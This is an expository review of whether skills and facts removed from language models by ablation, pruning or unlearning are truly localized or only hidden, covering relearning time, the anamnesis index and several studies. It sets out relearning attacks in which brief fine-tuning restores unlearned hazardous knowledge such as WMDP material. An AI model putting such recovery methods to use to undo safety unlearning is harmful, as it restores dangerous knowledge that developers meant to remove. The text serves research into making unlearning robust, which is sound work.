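# When a removed skill returns after brief training: what relearning shows about where a language model stored it

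## What it means to say a skill is localized, and why its return raises doubt

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. The weights connect simple units called neurons, which are arranged in layers, and also make up attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a score of how wrong the predictions are. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text (pretraining), then usually train it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose (fine-tuning).

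Researchers often report that a skill or a body of knowledge is localized in a small region of a model, meaning a chosen subset of its weights, neurons, attention heads or layers, although nothing in ordinary training assigns skills to regions. Their usual evidence is that the skill disappears when they delete or alter the region. But a little further training often brings the skill back, sometimes even when the training data seem unrelated to it. The skill's return casts doubt on the claim that it was stored in that region, but the return is hard to interpret because a skill can come back in several different ways.

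### Taking something out of a model

Ablation means switching a region off, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measuring what the model can no longer do. Pruning makes an ablation permanent by setting weights or neurons to zero.

Unlearning starts from data rather than from a region of the model. The developer picks a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which performance should be preserved, then changes the trained model until it no longer shows the unwanted knowledge. One motive is privacy, since models memorize personal details from their training text. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) note in *LACUNA* that the straightforward remedy, filtering the data and retraining from scratch, costs too much to be practical.

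Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method: it runs training backwards on the forget set, so that the loss there goes up. Developers commonly add ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write the combined loss as

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}},$$

where α sets how much the retain set counts. Gradient ascent can still make a model collapse, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a replacement loss, NPO, as a fix. It borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and keeps only the worse half: each forget-set answer counts as a rejected response with no preferred one beside it. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's activations, the values its neurons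 take as text passes through. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed it to disturb activations on hazardous text while holding them close to their original values on harmless text.

This work often uses two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, and marked a subset of the profiles as the forget set. Because the authors do not exist, a model that never trained on the profiles has no other source for the answers, so it provides a clean comparison. None of the existing unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried was effective. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25 percent.

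Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge that a malicious user would need. That inference is doubtful for a model that has just undergone unlearning. They also exclude fine-tuning after unlearning from the threats they consider, because a company that keeps its weights private can run the unlearning just before deploying the model. This exclusion is reasonable for such a company, but it leaves open whether the knowledge is gone.

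### A localization claim up close

A good example of a localization claim comes from Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with roughly 100 million weights, on 13 tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Then they asked how few of the fine-tuned weights they could keep. Write θ_pre for the pretrained weights, θ_ft for the fine-tuned ones, and γ for a mask with a 1 for every weight in the region and a 0 for every weight outside it. The grafted model is

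$$\bar{\theta}(\gamma) = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}},$$

where ⊙ multiplies weight by weight. Inside the region the model has its fine-tuned values, and everywhere else it goes back to its pretrained values. To find a good mask, Panigrahi and colleagues started from the weights that had moved most during fine-tuning and then adjusted the selection for 100 optimization steps to lower the loss on the task. The adjustment matters: at very small sizes, simply taking the weights that moved most gave much worse results.

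The regions they found contain at most 0.01 percent of the model's weights, fewer than 8,500, yet the grafted model kept at least 95 percent of the fine-tuned model's performance on every task in their main setting. Average accuracy fell from 92.0 to 91.3 percent on tasks with a single sentence as input, and from 84.3 to 80.9 percent on tasks that compare two sentences.

This test of sufficiency shows that the fine-tuned values in the region are enough to produce the skill when the rest of the model keeps its pretrained values. Those pretrained values matter, because when Panigrahi and colleagues set the remaining weights to zero instead, even regions covering 90 percent of the model captured nothing of the skill without retraining. So the 8,500 weights are better read as a small change that directs a capable model toward a task than as the place where the whole task is stored.

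A test of necessity would be the mirror image. It would return the region to its pretrained values and keep the fine-tuned values everywhere else:

$$(1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

A collapse in accuracy would mean that the region was necessary for the fine-tuned model's skill, while steady accuracy would mean that the other weights had learned the skill too. A high grafting score is compatible with either result, because a model may contain several regions that are each sufficient for the skill.

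Other results in the same work suggest caution about tying a skill to particular weights. Panigrahi and colleagues compared their grafts with BitFit, a method that trains only the biases (the constants added to each neuron's input, about 0.1 percent of the weights). On the sentiment task SST-2, BitFit reached 92.4 percent, level with the 92.3 percent of full fine-tuning, but the biases of an ordinarily fine-tuned model made a poor graft. So the same skill can end up in the biases or largely outside them, depending on which weights the training was free to change. The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also mattered. Models that Panigrahi and colleagues trained on a single task with the optimizer AdamW had no good sparse graft unless they added a penalty on how far the weights moved.

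### Three claims in one word

"The skill is localized in this region" can mean at least three things.

- **Necessity in use:** the intact model, as it stands, cannot perform the skill without the region.
- **Sole storage:** the information behind the skill is in the region and nowhere else.
- **Irreplaceability:** no other part of the model could take over the skill, even with more training.

A small invented network shows how much they differ. It stores two locker numbers, 7 for Ada and 4 for Ben. A question about Ada or Ben turns on that person's input. Each of three units, A, B and C, responds with its own weight for that person. The output is the sum of the three responses, each multiplied by an output weight.

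| Unit | Weight for Ada | Weight for Ben | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When asked about Ada, the network outputs 7, all of which comes from A. Setting A to zero drops the output to 0, so A is necessary for producing the answer. An ablation study would stop there and report that Ada's number is stored in A. But B also stores the number, so A is not the only place it is stored. B contributes nothing to the output only because its output weight is 0.

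We now hold A at zero and train the network on Ben's number alone, letting only B's output weight and C's incoming weights change. Training raises B's output weight to about 0.94, because that is the quickest way to get Ben's 4 back. This also raises the answer for Ada to about 6.6, although the number 7 never appeared in the training data.

Suppose B's weight for Ada were 0 instead. This second network would produce the same outputs as the original, both before and after the ablation. But A is now the only place that stores Ada's number, so training on Ben after the ablation leaves the answer for Ada at 0. Training on Ada's own number still restores the answer, because C's blank weight can rise to 7. A is therefore replaceable even though it was the only place that stored the number. It would be irreplaceable only if C were also removed.

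Each claim in the list is stronger than the one before it. If A is the only store of the skill, the intact network needs A. If nothing could replace A even with training, then no usable copy exists elsewhere for training to connect. The reverse implications don't hold, and an ablation alone supports only necessity in use.

### What a quick return could mean

When a skill vanishes after a region is removed and returns after brief training, the usual argument from relearning is that such brief training could not have taught the skill from nothing. On this argument, the information must have survived the removal, so the skill was never localized in the region.

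The argument from quick relearning to storage elsewhere often lacks support at each step. How much a brief training run can teach varies with the skill and has to be measured. If the removal altered the region without erasing it, information can survive inside the region as well as outside it. Where the conclusion does hold, it contradicts the claim that the skill was stored only in that region. It doesn't contradict the claim that the model needed the region to perform the skill, because what a model can do after retraining is not evidence of which parts it relied on before.

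There are four main explanations for a return, and they do different damage.

A removed skill can return because the information was also stored outside the region, as in unit B, and training connected that copy to the output. In that case, the region was not the only place the information was stored, and it was replaceable. The intact model may still have depended entirely on the region.

In **blocked access**, often called suppression, the information is still in the weights but no longer reaches the output. Which claim this undermines depends on where the information is. Suppose an unlearning method had changed A's output weight from 1 to 0 and left the 7 in place. Restoring that one weight would bring the answer back. This would show that the method hadn't removed the information, but it wouldn't count against sole storage. If researchers instead set a whole region to zero and the information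 turns out to be stored outside it, then the region only carried the information to the output, and the claim of sole storage is false.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes a controlled case in a small network. A useful signal for the suppressed feature remained below the threshold at which a unit produces any output, and restoring a single bias partly exposed it. The experimenters took that bias from a saved earlier version of the network, which an outsider would not normally have, and they do not claim that unlearning in language models works the same way. The case shows that this mechanism is possible, but not that it is common.

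**The model may rebuild the skill from general abilities.** In this case the information is gone, but the model can work the skill out again from a few examples. This counts only against the claim of irreplaceability. It is plausible for many skills. In experiments by Panigrahi and colleagues, a pretrained RoBERTa reached 90.5 percent on the sentiment task SST-2 after fine-tuning on a small (64-shot) sample, against 92.3 percent with a sample 64 times as large. If a model can learn to judge sentiment from so few examples the first time, relearning it from few examples after a removal is weak evidence that anything survived. Arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's phone number, are a better test because a model can't work them out from general abilities.

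**Teaching by the relearning data.** The data used to bring the skill back may itself teach it. If so, the skill's return again casts doubt only on irreplaceability and is not evidence about where the information used to be. Deeb and Roger rule this out by dividing the facts to be unlearned into two groups, chosen so that knowing one does not help in guessing the other. They retrain on one group and test on the other. Their example of a fact nobody can guess is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The design also requires checking that training on the first group does not raise accuracy on the second in a model that never learned either.

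More than one of these can be at work in the same experiment. If retraining can change the region itself, as when researchers prune the neurons for a concept and then retrain the whole model, the skill may return exactly where it was. Its return then doesn't count against the claim that the region is irreplaceable, which can be tested only if the region stays switched off throughout.

It is hard to look directly for the surviving information. Attribution methods score weights or neurons by their apparent contribution to an output, and could be used to locate a fact. But Boglioni and colleagues argue that checking a claimed location against an attribution method measures only whether the two agree, and both could be wrong. They avoided this problem by writing invented people's details into weights they had chosen beforehand, so they knew where the details were stored. Nobody knows this for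 an ordinary model, so researchers fall back on how fast the skill returns.

### Relearning time and the anamnesis index

The measure comes from work on image classifiers. In Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, the task was to make a network forget either a whole class of pictures or a hundred pictures from one class. One of the methods they compared was plain hiding, which deletes the class from the network's final layer. The result makes an error on every picture of that class, exactly as a network that had never seen the class would. To tell such networks apart, they retrained each one on the forgotten pictures and counted the epochs (full passes through the data) until the loss fell to a fixed threshold. With $M_t$ for model $M$ after $t$ epochs of relearning, $D_f$ for the forgotten data and ε for the threshold, relearning time is

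$$T_\varepsilon(M) = \min\{\, t : L_{D_f}(M_t) \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The network with the hidden class recovered quickly, and so did those that had been through gradient ascent or training on random labels. Golatkar and colleagues inferred that a network that recovers quickly probably still has the information in its weights, and most later work relies on this inference. They compared each recovery time with that of a network trained without the forgotten pictures.

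The comparison is essential because forgetting examples is different from failing on them. A network that had never seen the hundred celebrity photographs chosen for removal misclassified only 15.3 percent of them, because it had learned the same faces from other photographs. A network that misclassified all hundred would be more conspicuous and further from true forgetting.

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, built the comparison into the measure. They had noticed that some models regained most of their accuracy within a few steps and then took very long to close the last gap, so they counted steps only until accuracy on the forgotten classes came within a margin α of the original model's. They suggest a margin of 5 to 10 percent. Calling that count rt, they defined the anamnesis index as

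$$\text{AIN} = \frac{rt(M_u, M_{\text{orig}}, \alpha)}{rt(M_s, M_{\text{orig}}, \alpha)},$$

where $M_u$ is the model after unlearning, $M_{\text{orig}}$ the original, and $M_s$ a model trained from scratch without the forgotten data, in other words a never-taught baseline.

In the locker network, when B has its silent copy of Ada's number, relearning the number to within 5 percent of 7 takes 5 steps, using a step size of 0.01 and a squared-error loss. A network that never learned the number needs 299 steps. The index is therefore 5/299, or about 0.02, which shows that a trace of the number remained after ablation. No question put to the ablated network could have revealed that trace.

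An index near 1 means that relearning speed gives no evidence of leftover information, while values far below 1 suggest that some remains. Chundawat and colleagues read values far above 1 as a sign that the method altered the model so much that an observer could detect the unlearning. On a standard set of small photographs, one of their methods cut accuracy on the classes it was supposed to keep from 84 to 20 percent. Despite this damage, the model could relearn the forgotten class in about a ninth of the baseline's time, an index of 0.11.

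The ratio is unreliable when the baseline is fast. For two other networks, the index was 211 and 212 because the never-taught model reached the target within a single epoch, which made the divisor very small. The index is therefore not very informative for a skill that any decent model learns right away, and the two raw times are more useful.

Deeb and Roger object more generally to using relearning time as a measure. They argue that without a reliable baseline, one cannot tell from the number of steps whether information was hidden or removed. Dividing by the time a never-taught model takes answers that objection, but such a model is seldom available for a large language model, because making one means repeating the pretraining without the data in question. Dividing does not answer their other objection, which is that some methods are designed to make fine-tuning slow or difficult. A model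 treated that way could score near 1 with the information still in its weights.

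## Neurons for a concept are pruned and the model is retrained

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied where a removed concept reappears after retraining. They found the neurons most associated with place names in three small language models, set them to zero, retrained the models and ranked the neurons again. Performance returned within a few epochs. They concluded that the concept had moved from later layers to earlier ones, into neurons that had already responded to similar words. The recovery is clear, but the evidence for the move is much weaker, and their control experiment casts doubt on whether the pruned neurons were the important ones.

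### Ranking and removing the neurons

Lo and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT (66 million weights), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and a 12-layer GPT-2 for named entity recognition, in which a model marks the names in a text as people, places, organizations or miscellaneous. They trained the models for three epochs on CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of labelled text.

To find the neurons for places, they used a separate set of sentences in which words carry concept labels. They averaged each neuron's activation over the words with a given label. If $q(z)$ is the list of those averages for label $z$, the ranking score is

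$$r(z) = \sum_{z' \neq z} \left| q(z) - q(z') \right|.$$

With only two labels, place and not-place, this is the gap between a neuron's two averages. They sorted all the neurons by this gap, split the list into groups of 100 and gave each group a saliency score based on its position, with 1.0 for the top 100. Saliency is therefore a rank within one model and doesn't measure how much the model relies on a neuron.

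The researchers then pruned the top half of the list. Earlier work had removed neurons that were redundant for a task, but they wanted to remove the crucial ones and watch the model recover. They don't explain why they chose half rather than, say, a twentieth. Judging by how they number the neurons, DistilBERT has about 5,400 (768 for the word embeddings and 768 for each of six layers), so they pruned about 2,700.

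Pruning cut DistilBERT's F1 score from 0.937 to 0.034. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of actual names it finds. The score rose to 0.915 after two epochs of retraining and to 0.928 after eight.

But the damage went far beyond place names. Places make up about 30 percent of the names in the English test set, so a model that had lost only places would still find most of the other 70 percent. An overall score of 0.034 means that it recognized almost no names of any kind. When Lo and colleagues pruned the neurons for person names instead, the overall score fell to 0.037.

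The ranking may be part of the problem. Suppose one neuron's activation averages 0.9 on place names and 0.1 on other words, while another's averages 5 on place names and 4 on other words. The second ranks higher because its gap is larger (1 versus 0.8), even though the first is much more specific to place names. Pruning from the top of such a list can therefore remove neurons that the model uses for all kinds of text.

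### Where the concept reappeared

In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the salient neurons (those with saliency above 0.5) fell from 22.1 to 9.0 percent after pruning and retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 13.5 to 20.1 percent. These changes are the main evidence that the concept moved to earlier layers.

Some of that shift would happen without any relearning. Pruning removes the highest-ranked neurons, especially from the last layers, so lower-ranked neurons move up even if they haven't changed. Comparing the retrained model with the pruned model just before retraining would isolate the effect of retraining, but the layer shares compare it with the original model. The later layers also still hold the concept. In Lo and colleagues' map of individual DistilBERT neurons after eight epochs, the most salient neurons are still in those layers.

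A more basic problem is that the DistilGPT2 figures are inconsistent. Lo and colleagues report each layer's share of the salient neurons twice, once for concept pruning and once for random pruning. The two "before" columns should roughly agree, since both describe the fine-tuned model before any pruning, but the last layer's share is 25.8 percent in one and 7.0 percent in the other. The "before" column for random pruning instead matches the "after" column for concept pruning to within one percentage point in every layer, so one of the tables probably has its columns reversed. If it is the concept-pruning table, then the concept moved into DistilGPT2's last layer rather than out of it. There is some reason to suspect this, because the last layer's share in the 12-layer GPT-2 rose from 0.8 to 11.2 percent.

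The second part of the conclusion, that the concept returned in neurons that had previously responded to related concepts, rests on a similarity score. For each neuron, Lo and colleagues took the five words that accounted for most of the variation in its activation, before pruning and again after retraining. They turned each word into a vector representing its meaning, averaged each set of five, and computed the cosine of the angle between the two averages. A value near 1 means that the neuron responds to words similar to those it responded to before pruning, and they treated anything above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

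During retraining, one neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT took on geographical terms while keeping some of its old role. Its top words were originally "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs they were "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and by the eighth epoch "Bronze" had returned alongside "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

In DistilBERT, neurons with high saliency after retraining tended to have high similarity. But a neuron that has barely changed also has high similarity, and in DistilGPT2 most neurons scored above 0.5 whether or not they were salient for places. The run on person names fits the idea even less well. In that run, the last layer had a mean saliency of 0.872 after retraining, the highest reported for any layer, but a mean similarity of only 0.043. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link between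 the two measures.

### What the retraining could have taught

Retraining used the task's own training set, with the place names labelled. The English part has 14,987 sentences and 7,140 place names, so over two epochs the model saw labelled place names, which it had lost the ability to recognise, more than 14,000 times. The original fine-tuning lasted three epochs, so recovery took two-thirds as much training as learning the task did. That is not strikingly fast, and the model could have recovered this way even if none of the fine-tuned skill had survived.

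DistilGPT2's F1 score was 0.434 before pruning and 0.507 after pruning and eight epochs of retraining. Lo and colleagues suggest that recovery itself might improve performance. A simpler explanation is that the model still had more to learn from the data after its first three epochs of training, and kept learning during the next eight. Training the unpruned model for the same eight epochs would have tested this.

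The experiment also has no baseline model that was never taught the task. Lo and colleagues could have made a partial one by pruning the same neurons from the pretrained DistilBERT, before any training on the task, and then fine-tuning it for two epochs. If it also reached about 0.915, the recovery would be no evidence that anything from the original fine-tuning had survived. The baseline would have taken little compute, since they needed only about an hour on one graphics card to fine-tune, prune and retrain a model. It would not control for what the model learned about places in pretraining, such as that Damascus is a city. That would require pretraining a model on text without place names.

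### Could the pruned neurons grow back?

The recovery is evidence that the pruned neurons can be replaced, but only if they stayed at zero throughout retraining, so that the other half of the model had to take over the task.

Lo and colleagues leave it unclear whether they kept the pruned neurons at zero during retraining. Their pseudocode sets the weights to zero once and then retrains the model, with no step to keep them there. It also calculates similarity for pruned neurons that carry the concept after retraining, and there would be none if pruned neurons stayed inactive. But elsewhere they write that the concept moves to the "remaining neurons", and they describe the pruned neurons on their map for person names as inactive.

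Whether a zeroed neuron regrows without being held down depends on which of its weights the pruning removed. Take a neuron with incoming weights $w$ and activation $h = \sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $x$ is its input and $\sigma$ is a smooth function with $\sigma(0) = 0$. It passes $v h$ on to the next layer, where $v$ is its outgoing weight. If $\delta$ is the error signal that comes back from that layer, training changes the two sets of weights in proportion to

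$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \delta h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta \, v \, \sigma'(w \cdot x) \, x.$$

If only the incoming weights $w$ are zero, the second expression is generally nonzero because $v$ is nonzero, so the incoming weights start to grow back at the first step. If only the outgoing weight $v$ is zero, the first expression is generally nonzero, and $v$ grows back in the same way. But if both are zero, both expressions are zero and the neuron stays dead, even though its weights aren't frozen. Lo and colleagues write only that they set "the weights of the selected neurons" to zero, which could mean one set of weights or both.

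Setting the same neurons to zero again after retraining would have shown whether the recovery happened elsewhere or the model had come to depend on the old neurons again. Performance would have held in the first case and collapsed again in the second.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* damaged a model by fine-tuning it on corrupted data rather than by pruning, then retrained it on the original data. The model formed its original mechanisms again. A skill can therefore return through its original mechanism when nothing prevents retraining from rebuilding it.

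### Random pruning did more damage

As a control, Lo and colleagues removed the same number of neurons at random. They ran this control only on DistilGPT2, three times, and the table shows the average F1 scores next to those for concept pruning.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
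| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 6 epochs | 0.926 | 0.495 | 0.436 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

Removing the supposedly crucial neurons lowered DistilGPT2's score by about 11 percent, while removing random ones lowered it by about half. The difference is far larger than the variation between runs.

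This is the opposite of what should happen if the ranking had found the neurons the task depends on. A random half contains, on average, half of the top-ranked neurons and half of the bottom-ranked ones. If removing that mixture does more harm than removing the whole top half, the task probably depended heavily on neurons near the bottom of the list. Lo and colleagues take the small drop after concept pruning as confirmation that they had removed important features, but the larger drop after random pruning suggests otherwise. For DistilGPT2, the region was not even necessary in use, since the model kept nearly nine-tenths of its performance without it.

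They also argue that quick recovery is specific to concept pruning, because the randomly pruned model took longer to return to its starting level. But that model had much further to go, and it gained more in the first two epochs, 0.111 against 0.069 for the model that had lost its place-name neurons.

DistilBERT did collapse when it lost its top half of neurons, so that model depended on them in use. But without a random control on DistilBERT, nobody knows whether it would have survived losing any other half. The collapse therefore doesn't show that the neurons for place names mattered more than others.

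### Selective pruning and the test left undone

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, rank neurons in a way that avoids part of this trouble. Their selective pruning compares a neuron's importance on a forget set with its importance on a retain set:

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}.$$

Here $I$ is usually the neuron's average absolute activation, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The neuron that averages 0.9 on place names and 0.1 on other words now scores about 9, while the one that averages 5 and 4 scores 1.25. This reverses their order, so the neuron that is active on everything is less likely to be pruned.

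Their main target was the ability to predict computer code, with general text as the retain set. They pruned 2 percent of the neurons in the feed-forward layers (the parts of a model that process each position separately) at a time. They recalculated the scores after every step, because a backup part of a model sometimes takes over when another part is removed. In OPT-6.7B, which has 6.7 billion weights, accuracy fell by around 80 percent on code when it fell by 20 percent on general text. With lighter pruning, it fell by around 35 percent on code and 5 percent on general text. The neurons are therefore partly specialized, but pruning never removed the coding ability without also reducing accuracy on general text.

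How cleanly a skill separates also depends on the model. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned feed-forward neurons in OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the loss on code and the loss on general text was 59.6 percentage points, compared with 28.4 when they pruned attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, the gaps were almost equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that OPT's feed-forward neurons became more specialized because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, while Pythia was not.

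Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, searched GPT-2 models for sparse sets of weights needed to express particular collections of facts. The sets contained less than 2 percent of the weights searched, and removing them made it hard for a model to express those facts but left most of its other abilities intact. This is much better evidence that a model needs specific weights to express a fact than a collapse after losing half its neurons, but it doesn't show whether the facts would return after retraining.

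Pochinkov and Schoots expected pruning to be more likely than other methods to eradicate a behaviour rather than hide it. They identified the anamnesis index as the way to test this, but did not measure it because retraining large models is expensive. They also asked whether pruning removes a model's knowledge of programming or only blocks access to it by removing the ability to handle text laid out like code. A drop in accuracy is consistent with either.

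Their way of deleting neurons would suit a relearning experiment well. They set a feed-forward neuron's incoming weights, outgoing weights and incoming bias to zero, so by the equations above, ordinary retraining could not revive it, and any recovery would have to come through the rest of the model. The zeros also carry a risk, since *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) found that in image-generating models the positions of the pruned weights leak information about what was erased.

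A pruned model that became good at Python again after training on Python could have learned it anew. This problem is much easier to avoid with facts than with skills.

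## Forgotten facts return after training on other facts

Deeb and Roger tested unlearning with arbitrary facts, which can be divided so that knowing one part doesn't help in guessing the other. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on most of them, and measured whether the rest came back. The remaining facts nearly always came back if the model had learned them in pretraining.

### What removal would mean

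Deeb and Roger define removal by comparing two possible worlds. Suppose the World Health Organization dated from 1949 instead of 1948, and the training text had given that year. If unlearning really removes the fact, the weights it leaves behind should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. With θ for the trained weights, U for the unlearning process and Y for the right answer, the condition is

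$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the answer. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Any model with a rough sense of history can rule out a founding date a million years ago, whatever its developers have removed.

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for billions of weights, but a test score puts a floor under it. A question with four equally likely options leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. If someone can use the weights to answer such questions with accuracy p, then by a standard result called Fano's inequality the weights hold, per question, at least

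$$2 - H(p) - (1-p)\log_2 3 \ \text{bits}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

An accuracy of 83 percent requires the model to hold at least 1.07 bits per fact, while 31 percent requires only about 0.01. Accuracy doesn't set an upper limit on how much the model holds, because a model can hold all 2 bits per fact and still score 25 percent if the tester doesn't know how to extract them. Low accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that the information is absent.

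### Splitting the facts

Deeb and Roger randomly split the facts into a set T, which an imagined attacker can use for retraining, and a set V, which the attacker tries to recover. The unlearning covers both sets, so if it hid all the facts in a similar way, retraining on T may also bring back the facts in V.

They used four collections of facts.

| Dataset | Example of a fact | Where the model learned it |
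|---|---|---|
| Years | Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 | Pretraining |
| MMLU, a broad exam benchmark | A dynamometer wattmeter's moving coil circuit needs high resistance | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Linux's "seccomp" mode restricts a program's system calls | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Aidan Li's year of birth is 1965 | Fine-tuning |

To make the facts in T and V independent, they grouped MMLU's subjects into ten categories with little in common and drew T and V from different categories. They filtered WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to remove near-duplicates and questions that test skills, which left 785. The birthdays are random pairs of names and years, so the model had to learn them by fine-tuning before it could unlearn them.

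Deeb and Roger split each forget set into five parts of 157 questions, four for T (628 questions) and one for V. Their main model was Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights. They tried three unlearning methods: gradient difference (gradient ascent plus training on the retain set), RMU, and Random Incorrect Answer, which trains the model on a false statement for each wrong option. They tuned each method so that the model lost at most 5 percent of its accuracy on the retain set.

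They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format. For retraining, they tried six learning rates (the size of each training step) for up to six epochs, kept the best result, and repeated the procedure with a different choice of V.

### Most pretrained facts came back

Deeb and Roger report recovery as a ratio:

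$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

On the three pretrained datasets, the rate was at least 88 percent for every method. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in a model that Li and colleagues had themselves treated with RMU. Roger notes in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that no method came close to halving accuracy after retraining, even at unlearning strengths that began to destroy the model.

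In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on the related Llama 3.1 8B. On Years, the original model scored 68.4 percent. RMU cut this to 33.0 percent, and training on T brought it back to 64.3 percent, which is 94 percent of the original score.

That figure is probably too high because the original model, whose score is the denominator, was not trained on T. Training on T gives a model practice with the quiz format, which can raise its score without teaching it any of the facts in V. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The original model scored 63.2 percent on Years and the RMU model scored 68.3 percent after retraining, which would put recovery at 108 percent. If retraining had also raised the score of Xiao and colleagues' original model by the same 5.1 points,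 to 73.5 percent, their recovery rate would be 87 percent instead of 94.

The scale also doesn't start at zero, because a model that knew nothing would still score about 25 percent by guessing, which is 34 percent of 73.5. A rate of 87 percent is far above 34 percent, but a rate of 40 percent would be hardly any evidence of recovery.

The birthday results were very different. After gradient difference and Random Incorrect Answer, the recovery rate was under 35 percent. Because the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would produce a rate of about 25 percent, which means that the model had recovered little of what it had forgotten.

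Deeb and Roger also used the birthdays to check their whole design. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on T. It scored at most 31.2 percent on V, which is the never-taught baseline. That is slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing, but it is the best of many runs on a small test, with a margin of error they put at up to 5.5 points. So T teaches almost nothing about V.

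They couldn't run this check on the pretrained facts because it requires a model whose pretraining text never mentioned those facts. For those datasets, whether the facts are independent of each other depends on how they chose the questions. The facts in Years seem independent. For example, knowing the release date of Pac-Man doesn't help anyone choose between 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 for Juan Carlos's accession.

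### Stored in one half, hidden in the other

The most useful experiment for localization was a stress test Deeb and Roger ran on their own method. They made the hiding take place in a different part of the model from the storage, to see whether training on T would still reveal the facts.

First they fine-tuned the model on the birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, so the birthdays had to be stored in the first half. Then they froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second. Accuracy on the birthdays fell from 98 to 35 percent. Finally they trained the model on T, and accuracy on V rose to 83 percent.

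The never-taught model's best score was 31.2 percent, which rules out T having taught the missing birthdays. Even without that comparison, we would know that they had survived, because the unlearning had not changed any weights in the first half. Whatever those weights held about the birthdays before, they still held when accuracy was at 35 percent, and the retraining shows that this information was usable.

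The layers in the second half were frozen throughout the fine-tuning, so they held nothing about the birthdays before the unlearning. Altering them still made the birthdays vanish because the model needs those layers to carry information from the first half to the output, and damage along the way can block the answer. In the terms used for the locker network, this is blocked access. A researcher who knew only that the second half had been altered and the birthdays had vanished would, by the usual reasoning, wrongly conclude that the birthdays were stored there.

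This case is artificial and was hard to produce. The unlearning needed an extensive search for settings, and even the best settings took several attempts, whereas the retraining worked without repeated attempts. Deeb and Roger are unsure how well the result carries over to knowledge that is hidden in a model in more natural ways. But in general, making a fact disappear with an edit doesn't by itself show where the fact was stored. This is also a problem for methods that choose which weights to edit by tracing how a model looks facts up.

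Guo and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning often alters a few layers so that they mask knowledge still stored in the others. To prevent this, they take a block of layers from the unlearned model, insert it into the original model, freeze everything else and run the unlearning again, so that no other layer can do the masking. After this procedure, retraining raised accuracy on Years from 25.9 to only 36.0 percent, compared with 68.3 percent after gradient difference alone. The difference fits their explanation, but the extra round of unlearning may also have made the masking harder to undo.

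### Why fine-tuned facts behaved differently

Fine-tuning may change a model less deeply than pretraining does. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue that fine-tuning usually leaves older abilities in place and adds a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper.

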